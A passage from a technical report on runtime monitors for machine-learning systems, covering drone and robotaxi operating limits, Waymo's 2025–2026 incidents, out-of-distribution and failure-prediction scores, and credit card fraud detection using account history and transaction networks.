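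Discarding images leaves the aircraft without a person detector for as long as the monitor rejects the detector's output. Torens, Jünger and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but do not report what share of the images they discarded. Their scores do give a lower bound on the share of figures lost. A recall of 0.51 means that the detector found about 349 of the 684 figures. If it found 87% of the figures in the remaining images, those images contained at most about 401 figures. The discarded images must therefore have contained at least 283, or 41% of the total. This share results from the deliberate violations and doesn't indicate how many figures would be lost in normal service, but it does mean that much of the improvement came from discarding images that contained figures.

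Even within the limits, the detector missed about one figure in eight, and the limits can't be used to identify the images with misses. A hovering aircraft can take several images before it lands, so the detector may find a person it missed in an earlier frame. The extra images help less if the person is wearing gray on gray concrete, because the contrast is low in every frame.

### Tape on the lens

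For the twelfth flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty sensor. The drone flew at 40 meters and 5 meters per second, with the camera pointing straight down. The flight stayed within all the limits on altitude, speed and angle, but the images came out blurred.

The DLR software also calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the amount of edges. The first three looked much the same with and without the tape. To measure edges, the software applies a filter that responds to sharp changes in brightness, then calculates the share of pixels that exceed a threshold. This share was at most 0.01 on the taped flight and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so any cutoff between those values would have separated the two sets of images perfectly.

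Such a wide gap is encouraging, and even this simple statistic detected something that the flight data could not. But the blur was heavy, and the team looked for the difference after the flight. A thin film of dirt might give values in between. The results also don't include separate detection scores for the taped flight, so we can't tell how much the blur impaired detection.

It is unclear whether the taped flight counts as within the ODD. It met the three limits that Torens, Jünger and colleagues used to filter the images for their main result, which suggests that the 0.87 includes its blurred images. But their chart of image properties compares the taped flight with a group labeled "Flights within ODD", as if it were outside the ODD. If the main result left out the taped flight, some of the improvement may have come from removing blurred images rather than from applying the limits.

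If an engineer added "clean lens" to the list of conditions, the system would also need a way to check that the lens is clean, and the obvious way is to examine the image itself.

### The San Francisco blackout

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that automated cars generally respond to uncertainty by stopping and requesting remote assistance. This works well when only a few cars need help at the same time.

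On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the city, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited for an answer.

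According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the state regulator, its cars detected the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble with them for hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars operating in the affected area logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the regulator's category for cars that can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as congestion.

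SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city cautions that it did not design its records to measure such effects and that they probably leave out many incidents. The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the number of requests may not explain every delay.

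A limit monitor in each car would probably not have prevented this. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, and one car at one dark signal was not a problem. The trouble arose at the level of the fleet and its staff, when many cars asked for help at the same time. Koopman similarly called the episode an "operational management failure" and not, as far as he could tell, a software failure in the cars.

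Both of Waymo's remedies use context from outside the individual car, whose camera can detect a dark signal but not a district-wide power outage. An internal alert, which is a limit monitor for the whole fleet, now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations.

The regional mark looks more useful than the alert. Requests became unusual only about an hour before Waymo suspended service, so the alert could have gained little more time than that. The cars had been detecting dark traffic signals since noon, and someone who combined those detections could have marked the region hours earlier. But cars with this information drive on with less human checking while the streets are unusually disorderly. Waymo's accounts contain no figures on how well the new arrangement works.

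Regulators have settled little since the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, asked Waymo to explain the stoppages. Waymo answered that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling from September, covers permits, airports and the disclosure of ODDs but has no section on the blackout.

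San Francisco supervisors held their own hearing in March 2026. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologized but declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Outsiders would need this ratio to judge how many cars the operators can safely help at once.

California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that new state rules let emergency responders electronically close an area to automated vehicles, and that a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The blackout suggests that closing an area does little good if a car inside it is stuck. At 5:32 and 5:37 that evening, the city sent companies messages to avoid the area around a fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire unit on its way there.

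### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Two other problems at Waymo in 2026 show why the choice of operating limits matters. On April 20, an empty car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Its sensors had provided the information it needed, but it responded badly.

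Waymo then restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA (2026) describes the interim fix as tighter weather constraints and updated maps, with a permanent remedy still in development. These restrictions use weather and location as proxies for water on the road. They are a sensible stopgap, but a weather limit would miss flooding from a burst water main on a sunny day and can restrict driving in a storm even when the road is passable.

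Construction zones are harder still. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. The recall covered 3,871 robotaxis. The notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), attributes the events to the cars failing to recognize the zones, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo paused its freeway service and gradually resumed it from late July. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that on November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several again entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

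California describes an ODD by features such as geographic area, roadway type, speed range and weather. Features this broad don't distinguish an open freeway from one with a closed lane. A limit that excluded construction zones would be more precise, but the monitor would need a way to recognize them. If it relied on the car's reading of the signs, it would fail whenever the car misread them. A schedule of construction work would provide an independent check, and it might have helped in Phoenix, where the closures were planned. The schedule would not include a patrol car that slows traffic without notice.

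The DMV's ban avoids this difficulty, because freeways are marked on any map. But it also stops every freeway trip that would have gone well. Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. The overall figure doesn't establish that this holds on freeways, but if it does, the ban could make some journeys more dangerous by sending passengers back to cars with human drivers.

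## Detecting unusual or failure-prone inputs

The German drone's images showed signs of the tape on its lens, but its flight data did not. An *input monitor* looks for this kind of change by comparing new inputs with the model's training data, so nobody has to list every dangerous condition in advance.

To build most input monitors, engineers fit a statistical description to the training inputs. The monitor scores each new input by its distance from that description and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that a chosen share of familiar inputs, such as 1% or 5%, would cause false alarms. They can't set it to catch a chosen share of failures, because they have no examples of the conditions that worry them. As Stocco, Calzana and colleagues point out in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), anyone who had such examples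 would use them to train a better model. Engineers therefore learn a monitor's recall, the share of failures it catches, only from tests.

### Three ways to score an input

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If it has learned only from sunny roads, it will usually rebuild a sunny road well and a snowstorm badly. For an image x and its reconstruction x′, each made up of N pixel values, the *reconstruction error* is the mean squared difference:

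d(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This score requires no access to the model that the monitor protects. It also contains no information about that model, except that the monitor and the model learned from the same images.

The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the model's *features*, which are the activations in a late layer, usually the last one before the output. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, along with a covariance matrix Σ (a matrix here, not a sum) that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. An input with features h then scores:

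D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose there is one class and two features, the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road. In the training images, the sky averages 140 with a standard deviation of 20, and the road averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The two have a correlation of 0.9, because a sunnier day brightens both. A new image has a sky of 170 and a road of 85. Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, which is ordinary, since about 13% of normally distributed values are at least that far away. If a and b are the two deviations and ρ is the correlation, the formula becomes:

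D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²) = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45

If the road had a brightness of 115 instead, b would be +1.5 and D² would be 2.4. About 1% of familiar images would have a D² above 9.2, so a monitor with that threshold would accept the bright road and flag the dark one. Separate checks on the sky and the road would accept both images.

*Confidence scores* come from the end of the model. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

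p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest probability is low. The *energy score* uses only the denominator:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 10 and 8 give the same top probability, 88%, as logits of 2 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies differ, at −10.1 and −2.1. The higher energy of the second pair is a sign that neither class fits the input well.

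In this report's terms, only the reconstruction error monitors the input. The other two scores monitor internals or outputs, though researchers have long used all three to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the name "OOD monitor" for methods that read only the input and its metadata. When an alarm is based on a model's features, an engineer can't tell whether the image is strange or the model has misread an ordinary one.

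### SelfOracle and its later tests

Stocco and colleagues' monitor, SelfOracle, measures reconstruction error on images from a car's front camera. It averages the error over recent frames so one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. To choose a threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on sunny drives and picked the value that 5% or 1% of those errors should exceed. For one of their data sets, the fitted distribution has an average error of about 0.038 and a 1% threshold of about 0.065.

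They tested SelfOracle in a simulator, with three models that had learned to keep to their lane in sunshine. The simulator added darkness, rain, snow or fog, and the cars sometimes crashed or left the road. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. One of the two best autoencoders gave these results:

| Target false alarm rate | Recall | Precision | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in altered conditions |
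|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 28% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 32% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% recall with a 1% false alarm rate, but no row of the results has this combination. The monitor met its target false alarm rate only in sunshine. In altered conditions, where an operator would most need the monitor, the false alarm rate was well above the target, and about seven in ten alarms were false.

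Stocco and colleagues report warnings up to six seconds before a failure. To their surprise, performance fell only slightly as they lengthened the warning time. They suspect this is partly because conditions on their tracks were bad nearly all the time. A simple rain detector would also go off six seconds before a crash in the rain, but it would go off on every wet stretch the car handled well too.

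Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle again in the same simulator, on 265 failures. Some of these happened in ordinary sunshine because the driving model was faulty. SelfOracle's recall averaged 95% in extreme weather, 84% in milder weather and 57% for the faulty models. For the faulty models, recall was 82% one second before the failure and 41% three seconds before, probably because the view looked normal until the car began to drift off the road.

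The same team also tried *deep ensembles*, in which several copies of a driving model are trained from different random starting points and the monitor measures how much their steering commands disagree. An ensemble of 50 copies had a recall of 100%, 90% and 93% on the three groups, with a precision of at least 91%. Each method used the threshold that worked best on the test data, so all of these figures somewhat overstate performance. Grewal and colleagues trained new, sound models for the ensembles and ran them on images from existing simulations, so the copies were not the models that had crashed. This suggests that the ensembles did well because the images contained much more warning than SelfOracle extracted, rather than because the monitor had access to the inside of the failing model.

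SelfOracle did badly on a modern driving model. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) retrained its autoencoders on 125,969 images and applied them to Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter Nvidia model that explains each maneuver in words before planning a path. They hand-labeled 100 plans whose explanations were sound and found nine that were unsafe. One autoencoder flagged three of the nine, along with 16 of the 91 safe plans. Another flagged none of the nine and three safe plans. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes, the two autoencoders flagged one and two plans, respectively. These samples are too small to measure recall precisely, but it was far below 77%. One unsafe plan was a left turn into a curb, and the camera image before a turn like that can look ordinary.

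Newer failure predictors use more than camera input. *EvoEye* (2026) combines signals from different modules of a driving system. At a target false alarm rate of 5%, it gave a median warning of 4.2 seconds in simulated highway driving and 2.8 seconds in simulated city driving. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared a probe of a planning model's internals with a monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. The probe predicted large planning errors with an AUROC of 0.868, while the monitor without internals reached 0.924. On a mapping task, the model's outputs alone also did better than a probe, by 0.825 to 0.780. The probes did well enough that an engineer who tested only them might have concluded that access to the internals was necessary.

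### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object to the goal of OOD detection. They argue that a monitor should flag the inputs that the model will get wrong, whether or not they are familiar. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here X is the set of possible inputs, f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in the scope D_f and reject all others. The training distribution depends only on the data, whereas the scope is specific to one model and can change whenever engineers retrain it.

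A model can handle some inputs correctly even when they are unlike its training data. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all of these brightened photographs would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. With more brightening, accuracy fell to 55.2% and then 37.9%, and there is no obvious point at which the photographs left the training distribution.

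Other inputs are familiar, but the network still fails on them, as it did on 6.3% of unaltered photographs. These inputs are more dangerous because an OOD detector that works as intended will not flag them.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to find out how much this matters, using each image's known source to decide whether to reject it. They tested 54 scenarios by pairing two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. These images showed new classes of object, had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. The detector's median recall for the network's errors was below 93% even on new classes, which should be the easiest case because a network can never be right about a class it doesn't have. Recall was lower for the other two types of image. Precision was also lower, because the networks were often right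 about altered images.

These figures probably overstate the recall of OOD detection, which depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose the network with 93.7% accuracy receives 10,000 familiar photographs and makes 630 errors. If it also receives 10,000 photographs of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If it receives only 100 photographs of new classes, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. A system that mostly receives the kind of input it was trained on is closer to the second case.

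Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors. One practical suggestion is to fit a monitor without the training images that the model gets wrong, so that the monitor doesn't learn to treat them as safe. This takes almost no extra effort, and for a monitor that draws boxes around the features of training images, it raised average recall from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%.

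Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reach the same view with larger models. On paintings, cartoons and similar renditions of familiar objects, a standard network classified 36% of images correctly, while a large version of CLIP, a model trained on much more varied data, classified 88% correctly. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar therefore discards more correct answers as models improve. Averly and Chao also found that the largest softmax probability, the oldest and simplest confidence score, generally did better than newer scores at detecting misclassified images of known classes, but no single method was best at detecting images of new classes.

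A perfect scope monitor is unrealistic. For a model that chooses between two answers, building one would be as hard as perfecting the model, because switching the answer at every alarm would correct every error. Scope is more useful as a standard for scoring imperfect monitors, and Guérin and colleagues seem clearly right about that.

### Can a classifier recognize what it never learned?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be worthwhile, but argue that scores taken from an ordinary classifier are unsuited to it.

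One study trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Any distance score computed on activations, including a language model's, could have this problem.

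Confidence scores have a different weakness, which is that a classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs. Many ordinary photographs, for example, contain several objects, which makes the classifier unsure of the label. It can also be confident about something it has never encountered. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

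The usual remedies did not solve this. Combining features with confidence helped on some data sets but not on others. Training a model to be unsure about a sample of odd images lowered its accuracy on altered but legitimate images by more than 10%. Results improved slowly as models got larger. Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement within an ensemble is the wrong measure, because it shrinks as the models get more data of the familiar kind, even though unfamiliar inputs still occur.

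One might instead ignore the classifier and estimate how common an input is in the training data. But rarity is not enough either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input comes from a different distribution depend on a ratio:

odds(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data centered on 0 and unfamiliar data centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare in the familiar data, so they get the same rarity score. But 2 is about seven times as likely in the unfamiliar data as in the familiar data, while −2 is only about 1/400 as likely. To use the ratio of these likelihoods, a designer must know roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, and designers usually don't know that.

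An operator who cares mainly about failures can discount some of this. When a classifier's uncertainty about a familiar photograph of several objects raises an alarm, Li and colleagues count the alarm as a mistake. It may be a good alarm by Guérin and colleagues' standard, because the classifier could easily choose the wrong label. Ensembles predicted crashes well for Grewal and colleagues, even though ensembles can be poor at recognizing new kinds of input. A network that confidently calls a dog a cat still fails by either standard.

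### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The best argument for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is that it treats unfamiliar inputs as lacking evidence of safety, whether or not the model would have failed on them. For example, if nobody has tested a runway detector in fog, the airline has no grounds for trusting it in fog, even when it happens to be right.

Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, keep out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as one of three checks. In their design for landing aircraft, the first monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with the operational design domain (ODD). The second checks the same four image properties the German team used, and the third checks the features the model computes from the image. They score each monitor by the share of the model's errors it filters out and the share of correct results it wrongly rejects.

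Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public runway data set the team used met the ODD's limits on position and angle. An OOD monitor fitted to the whole set would have treated approaches outside the ODD as familiar, so the team removed the other images first. Adding checks also increases false alarms. If the checks on the four image properties each rejected 1% of familiar images independently, together they would reject 3.9%. Because the monitor checks each property separately, it would also miss odd combinations like the bright sky over the dark road.

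An alarm about the input alone is also easier to act on, because an engineer can collect more images of that kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes two uses for OOD detection at run time. It can catch individual anomalies, and it can trigger retraining and a review of the safety case when inputs shift as a group. Guérin and colleagues' objection is weaker against the second use, because a shift can be a reason to retest the model even if the model has handled it well so far.

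*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for images that look valid but produce a confident, unsupported answer. The monitor checks whether the model's internals contain the meaningful features its predictions normally rely on, and discards the prediction if they are absent. The paper calls such images "out of model scope", but its test differs from Guérin and colleagues' because a model could have all the right features and still put the runway in the wrong place.

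### Failures that no input score can detect

A better score could in principle detect when a network misclassifies a dog as a cat, because the dog is visible in the picture, but the input contains no evidence of other failures.

Guérin and colleagues' definition assumes that each input x has a single right answer, Ω(x). This is reasonable for a photograph of a dog, but the right response to "scan the office network" depends on who owns the network. The definition would therefore need a second variable, Ω(x, c), where c is the context. A score computed from x alone cannot account for c. If the right answer can change over time (concept drift), c must include the date.

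The missing fact can also be physical. When a child is hidden behind a parked van, the camera image looks like thousands of harmless images of parked vans. An input score also misses failures that depend on chance.

Some failures involve many inputs that are each ordinary. During the San Francisco blackout, an input monitor in each Waymo car could have correctly accepted every image while the queue for remote help grew.

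## Account history and networks in fraud detection

A thief with a stolen card number can make a purchase that looks like thousands of legitimate ones. To recognize the fraud, a bank needs to know the card owner's habits, such as where and how often they normally shop. Fraud detection is therefore useful for studying baseline monitors.

For a card payment, the input is the transaction's fields, such as the amount, time, country and type of merchant. The context is the account's past and its links to other accounts and merchants. The target of detection is usually fraud by a person, rather than a mistake or unwanted conduct by a model. AI providers can build similar baselines from their users' accounts, but the banking results are only evidence about which signals help, not about the motives an AI system might have.

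A transaction's own fields contain useful information. In *APATE*, Van Vlasselaer, Bravo and colleagues (2015) studied online purchases made with Belgian cards. About 8.5% of the purchases were outside the EU, and 5.4% of those were fraudulent, compared with 0.05% of purchases within Belgium. Flagging every purchase outside the EU would have caught about 57% of the fraud, but nearly 19 out of 20 alarms would have been false.

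### From payments to a spending pattern

*Transaction aggregation* summarizes an account's past in numbers that a model can use when it judges a new payment. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016), in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, describe the procedure:

1. Select the payments made with the same card in a fixed period before the new one, such as 24 hours.
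2. Group them, for example by keeping only those with the same country and type of transaction as the new payment.
3. Count the payments in the group and add up their amounts.

For a payment i and a period of t hours, the selected set is:

S_i = {earlier payments l : card_l = card_i and time_i − time_l < t}

The two basic aggregates are the size of this set and the sum of its amounts. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues illustrate them with one customer's payments over three days:

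| Time | Type and country | Amount | Past 24 hours: count | Past 24 hours: total | Same type and country: count | Same type and country: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1, 18:20 | Shop, Luxembourg | €250 | 0 | €0 | 0 | €0 |
| Jan 1, 20:35 | Shop, Luxembourg | €400 | 1 | €250 | 1 | €250 |
| Jan 1, 22:30 | Cash machine, Luxembourg | €250 | 2 | €650 | 0 | €0 |
| Jan 2, 00:50 | Shop, Germany | €50 | 3 | €900 | 0 | €0 |
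| Jan 2, 19:18 | Shop, Germany | €100 | 3 | €700 | 1 | €50 |
| Jan 2, 23:45 | Shop, Germany | €150 | 2 | €150 | 2 | €150 |
| Jan 3, 00:00 | Shop, Luxembourg | €10 | 3 | €300 | 0 | €0 |

(The paper prints €400 as the total in the last row, but the three earlier payments add up to €300.)

The €50 purchase in Germany is unremarkable on its own. The aggregates show that it followed €900 of spending in under seven hours, and that nobody had used the card in a German shop during the previous day. This could be theft, or the customer may have driven across the border. By the end of January 2, the card has three recent German purchases, so shopping there looks normal for it even if a thief is using it. Aggregates over a short period make sudden changes visible, but a thief's purchases soon become part of the baseline, which is one reason to calculate the same aggregates over several periods. Correa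 Bahnsen and colleagues used eight in earlier work, from one hour to a week.

An ordinary average can mislead for times of day. If a customer shops at 2:00, 3:00, 22:00 and 23:00, the average is 12:30, when this customer never shops. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues instead fit a von Mises distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a 24-hour clock, which gives an average of 0:30 for these four times. They then give the model a yes-or-no feature for whether a new payment falls within the customer's usual hours.

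The team measured results in money:

savings = (fraud caught − cost of handling alarms) / total fraud

If fraud totals €1,000, a model that catches €700 of it and raises 40 alarms at €2.50 each has savings of 60%. Using no model gives savings of zero.

The paper reports tests of several models on 236,735 transactions, 1.5% of them fraudulent. Adding aggregates to the raw fields greatly increased savings, but the paper describes the average gain as a doubling in one place and as a 201% increase, which would be a tripling, in another. The two figures could be compatible if they were averaged differently, because a weak model whose savings rise from 5% to 25% adds a 400% increase to an average of percentage increases. With finer groupings and the time-of-day feature, the reported increase reached 287%.

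Models that had only the aggregates also saved more than models that had only the raw fields. This is close to a direct comparison of context and input, and the result favors context. But when a thief uses a card several times, the later aggregates include the thief's earlier purchases, so part of this "context" is the fraud being detected. The team also ran the test on a group of transactions it chose for its high fraud rate, whereas only about one transaction in 3,000 was fraudulent in the full data.

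### Fewer false alarms at a Spanish bank

For *Solving the “false positives” problem in fraud prediction* (2017), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues worked with the Spanish bank BBVA. They used software that generates features automatically by combining simple operations. For example, it might extract the hour of each payment and then average the hours for each card. Other features included the number of different merchants and countries in the card's history.

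They compared their model with the bank's existing system on 1.85 million transactions. The costs below combine missed fraud with the fees the bank would lose by blocking honest purchases:

| System | False alarms | Missed frauds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model, transaction fields only | 162,302 | 5,061 | €915,129 |
| New model, fields and card history | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
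| Same model, adjusted for amounts | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The paper's main result is that behavioral features cut false alarms by 54%, based on the first and last rows. This figure combines the effects of better signals and a new model. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the signals, because both rows use the same type of model at a recall of about 89%. In that comparison, card history reduced false alarms by 67% and raised precision from 19% to 41%.

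However, the version with the fewest false alarms cost more than the system the bank already had, because it missed some expensive frauds. The team fixed this by multiplying each payment's estimated probability of fraud by its amount before applying a threshold. This interrupted more honest customers but greatly reduced losses. A monitor for other kinds of failure would need a similar adjustment if some failures do far more harm than others.

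Every card in this test had at least one fraudulent payment. In the bank's whole log, fewer than one transaction in 5,000 was reported as fraud, so precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic.

Wedge and colleagues also calculated the historical features only once every 35 days. Precision fell from 41% to 36%, still nearly twice as high as without history. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a card's long-term habits, which don't require instant updates. Recent activity still mattered for expensive frauds. The amount-adjusted model cost the bank about €67,000 more with the less frequent updates.

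### How suspicion spreads through a network

A card's own past won't help if its number has just leaked from a shop and the thief spends cautiously. Other customers of that shop may already have reported fraud, though. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues use such links by building a network in which every transaction connects one card to one merchant. Confirmed frauds start with a suspicion score, which then spreads:

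ξ_k = 0.85 Q ξ_{k−1} + 0.15 z

Here ξ_k is the list of scores after k rounds. Q describes how each card, merchant or transaction divides its score among its neighbors, and z puts some suspicion back on the confirmed frauds in every round. Recent links and frauds get more weight. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing much.

Suppose a thief uses Ana's card at a garage. Ana also uses it at a bakery, and Ben uses his own card at the garage. If all three payments are equally recent, the scores settle at:

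| Part of the network | Suspicion score |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment | 0.30 |
| Ana's card and the garage | 0.18 each |
| Ana's bakery payment and Ben's garage payment | 0.12 each |
| The bakery and Ben's card | 0.05 each |

Ben's card is now slightly suspicious, although nothing has happened to it. This is useful if the garage leaked card numbers, but unfair to Ben if the thief happened to shop there. A new payment inherits a share of the scores of its card and its merchant. The share is smaller if the card or merchant has many recent payments, so one fraud at a supermarket barely raises the score of the next shopper's payment.

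Van Vlasselaer and colleagues compared sets of signals by their *AUC*, another name for the AUROC in earlier sections. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random honest payment. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of such pairs that the monitor ranks in the wrong order (counting ties as half):

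| Signals | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction and history features | 0.955 | 4.5% |
| Network features | 0.920 | 8.0% |
| All of them | 0.986 | 1.4% |

Combining the two sets of signals removed about two-thirds of the ranking errors that the better set made alone. The network scores were only weakly correlated with the other features, so they seem to have added information the model didn't already have. But both sets mix input and context, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The first set includes the payment's own amount and region as well as the card's past, and the network scores depend on which card and merchant the new payment involves.

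AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no bank would use. When Van Vlasselaer and colleagues allowed false alarms on at most 1% of legitimate payments, the full model caught 87% of fraud. At the overall fraud rate of 0.78% in the paper's regional breakdown, about 41% of the alarms would be correct.

The labels may also make the model look more accurate than it is. A payment counted as fraudulent if the card company's existing checks had rejected it or a customer had reported it, so part of the AUC may measure agreement with those checks. Any fraud that nobody noticed counted as a legitimate payment.

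The two most important variables in the combined model both concerned the merchant. *Context-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Jurgovsky, 2019) found instead that aggregates of a customer's payments were more useful than aggregates of a merchant's. The results may differ because a merchant's network score includes confirmed frauds, while a count of its sales does not.

### Models that read the whole history

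Aggregates discard the order of payments. A €5 purchase followed by one of €900 might be a thief testing a card before using it, but the count and total would be the same if the €900 purchase came first. A *sequence model* keeps the order by reading the payments one after another.

In early work, Jurgovsky tried a type of neural network with a memory for earlier steps and found it promising for detecting fraud in shop purchases but inadequate for online ones. Online detection improved more with outside information about countries and calendar events.

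Newer models are much larger and use the transformer design behind language models. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model that combines customers' behavior with signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks send when they decline a payment. According to *CADENCE* (2026), it was trained on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next purchase. *TransactionGPT* (2025) uses three transformers, which encode the fields, the individual transactions and the whole sequence.

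A model that predicts a customer's next purchase from their history can serve as a baseline monitor, because it assigns low probability to purchases that don't fit that history. For example, it might predict a purchase of about €40, with roughly two-thirds of the probability between €20 and €80. On a logarithmic scale, which suits such amounts, a purchase of €640 is four standard deviations above the prediction. For a customer who often buys furniture, the range would be wider and the same purchase less improbable.

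These models make input and context harder to distinguish. Past payments are context for a detector that receives only the current transaction, but they are input to a model that processes the whole sequence. A probe of such a model could therefore find signs of the account's history in its internals. It still matters who controls each piece of data, because a thief can choose the amount and time of the next purchase but can't change the owner's past purchases.

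The newest results support combining signals, although they don't show how much each one adds. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from a payment company in the Ant International group, combines transaction sequences, ordinary fields and links between accounts in one model. In the company's comparisons, adding behavioral and relational information to the ordinary fields improved risk detection. Adapting the trained model to a new business also improved a business metric by 34.5% compared with training the same design from scratch, but this measures the value of earlier training, not of history or links.

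Larger models don't perform better on every task. *CADENCE* also describes PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million people and adapted to fraud detection, among other uses. PRAGMA only modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would recur, and making the model a hundred times larger hardly changed the improvement.

### When the real customer pays a criminal

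In an *authorized payment scam*, which British banks call authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks an account's owner into sending money. The owner may use their usual phone, enter the right password and confirm the payment, so checks for impostors don't flag the scam.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking association, reports 248,070 cases of these scams in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19% from the year before. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports losses of £316 million and 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, up 22% and 25% from the first half of 2025. Losses from unauthorized fraud fell by 2% to £343.5 million over the same period.

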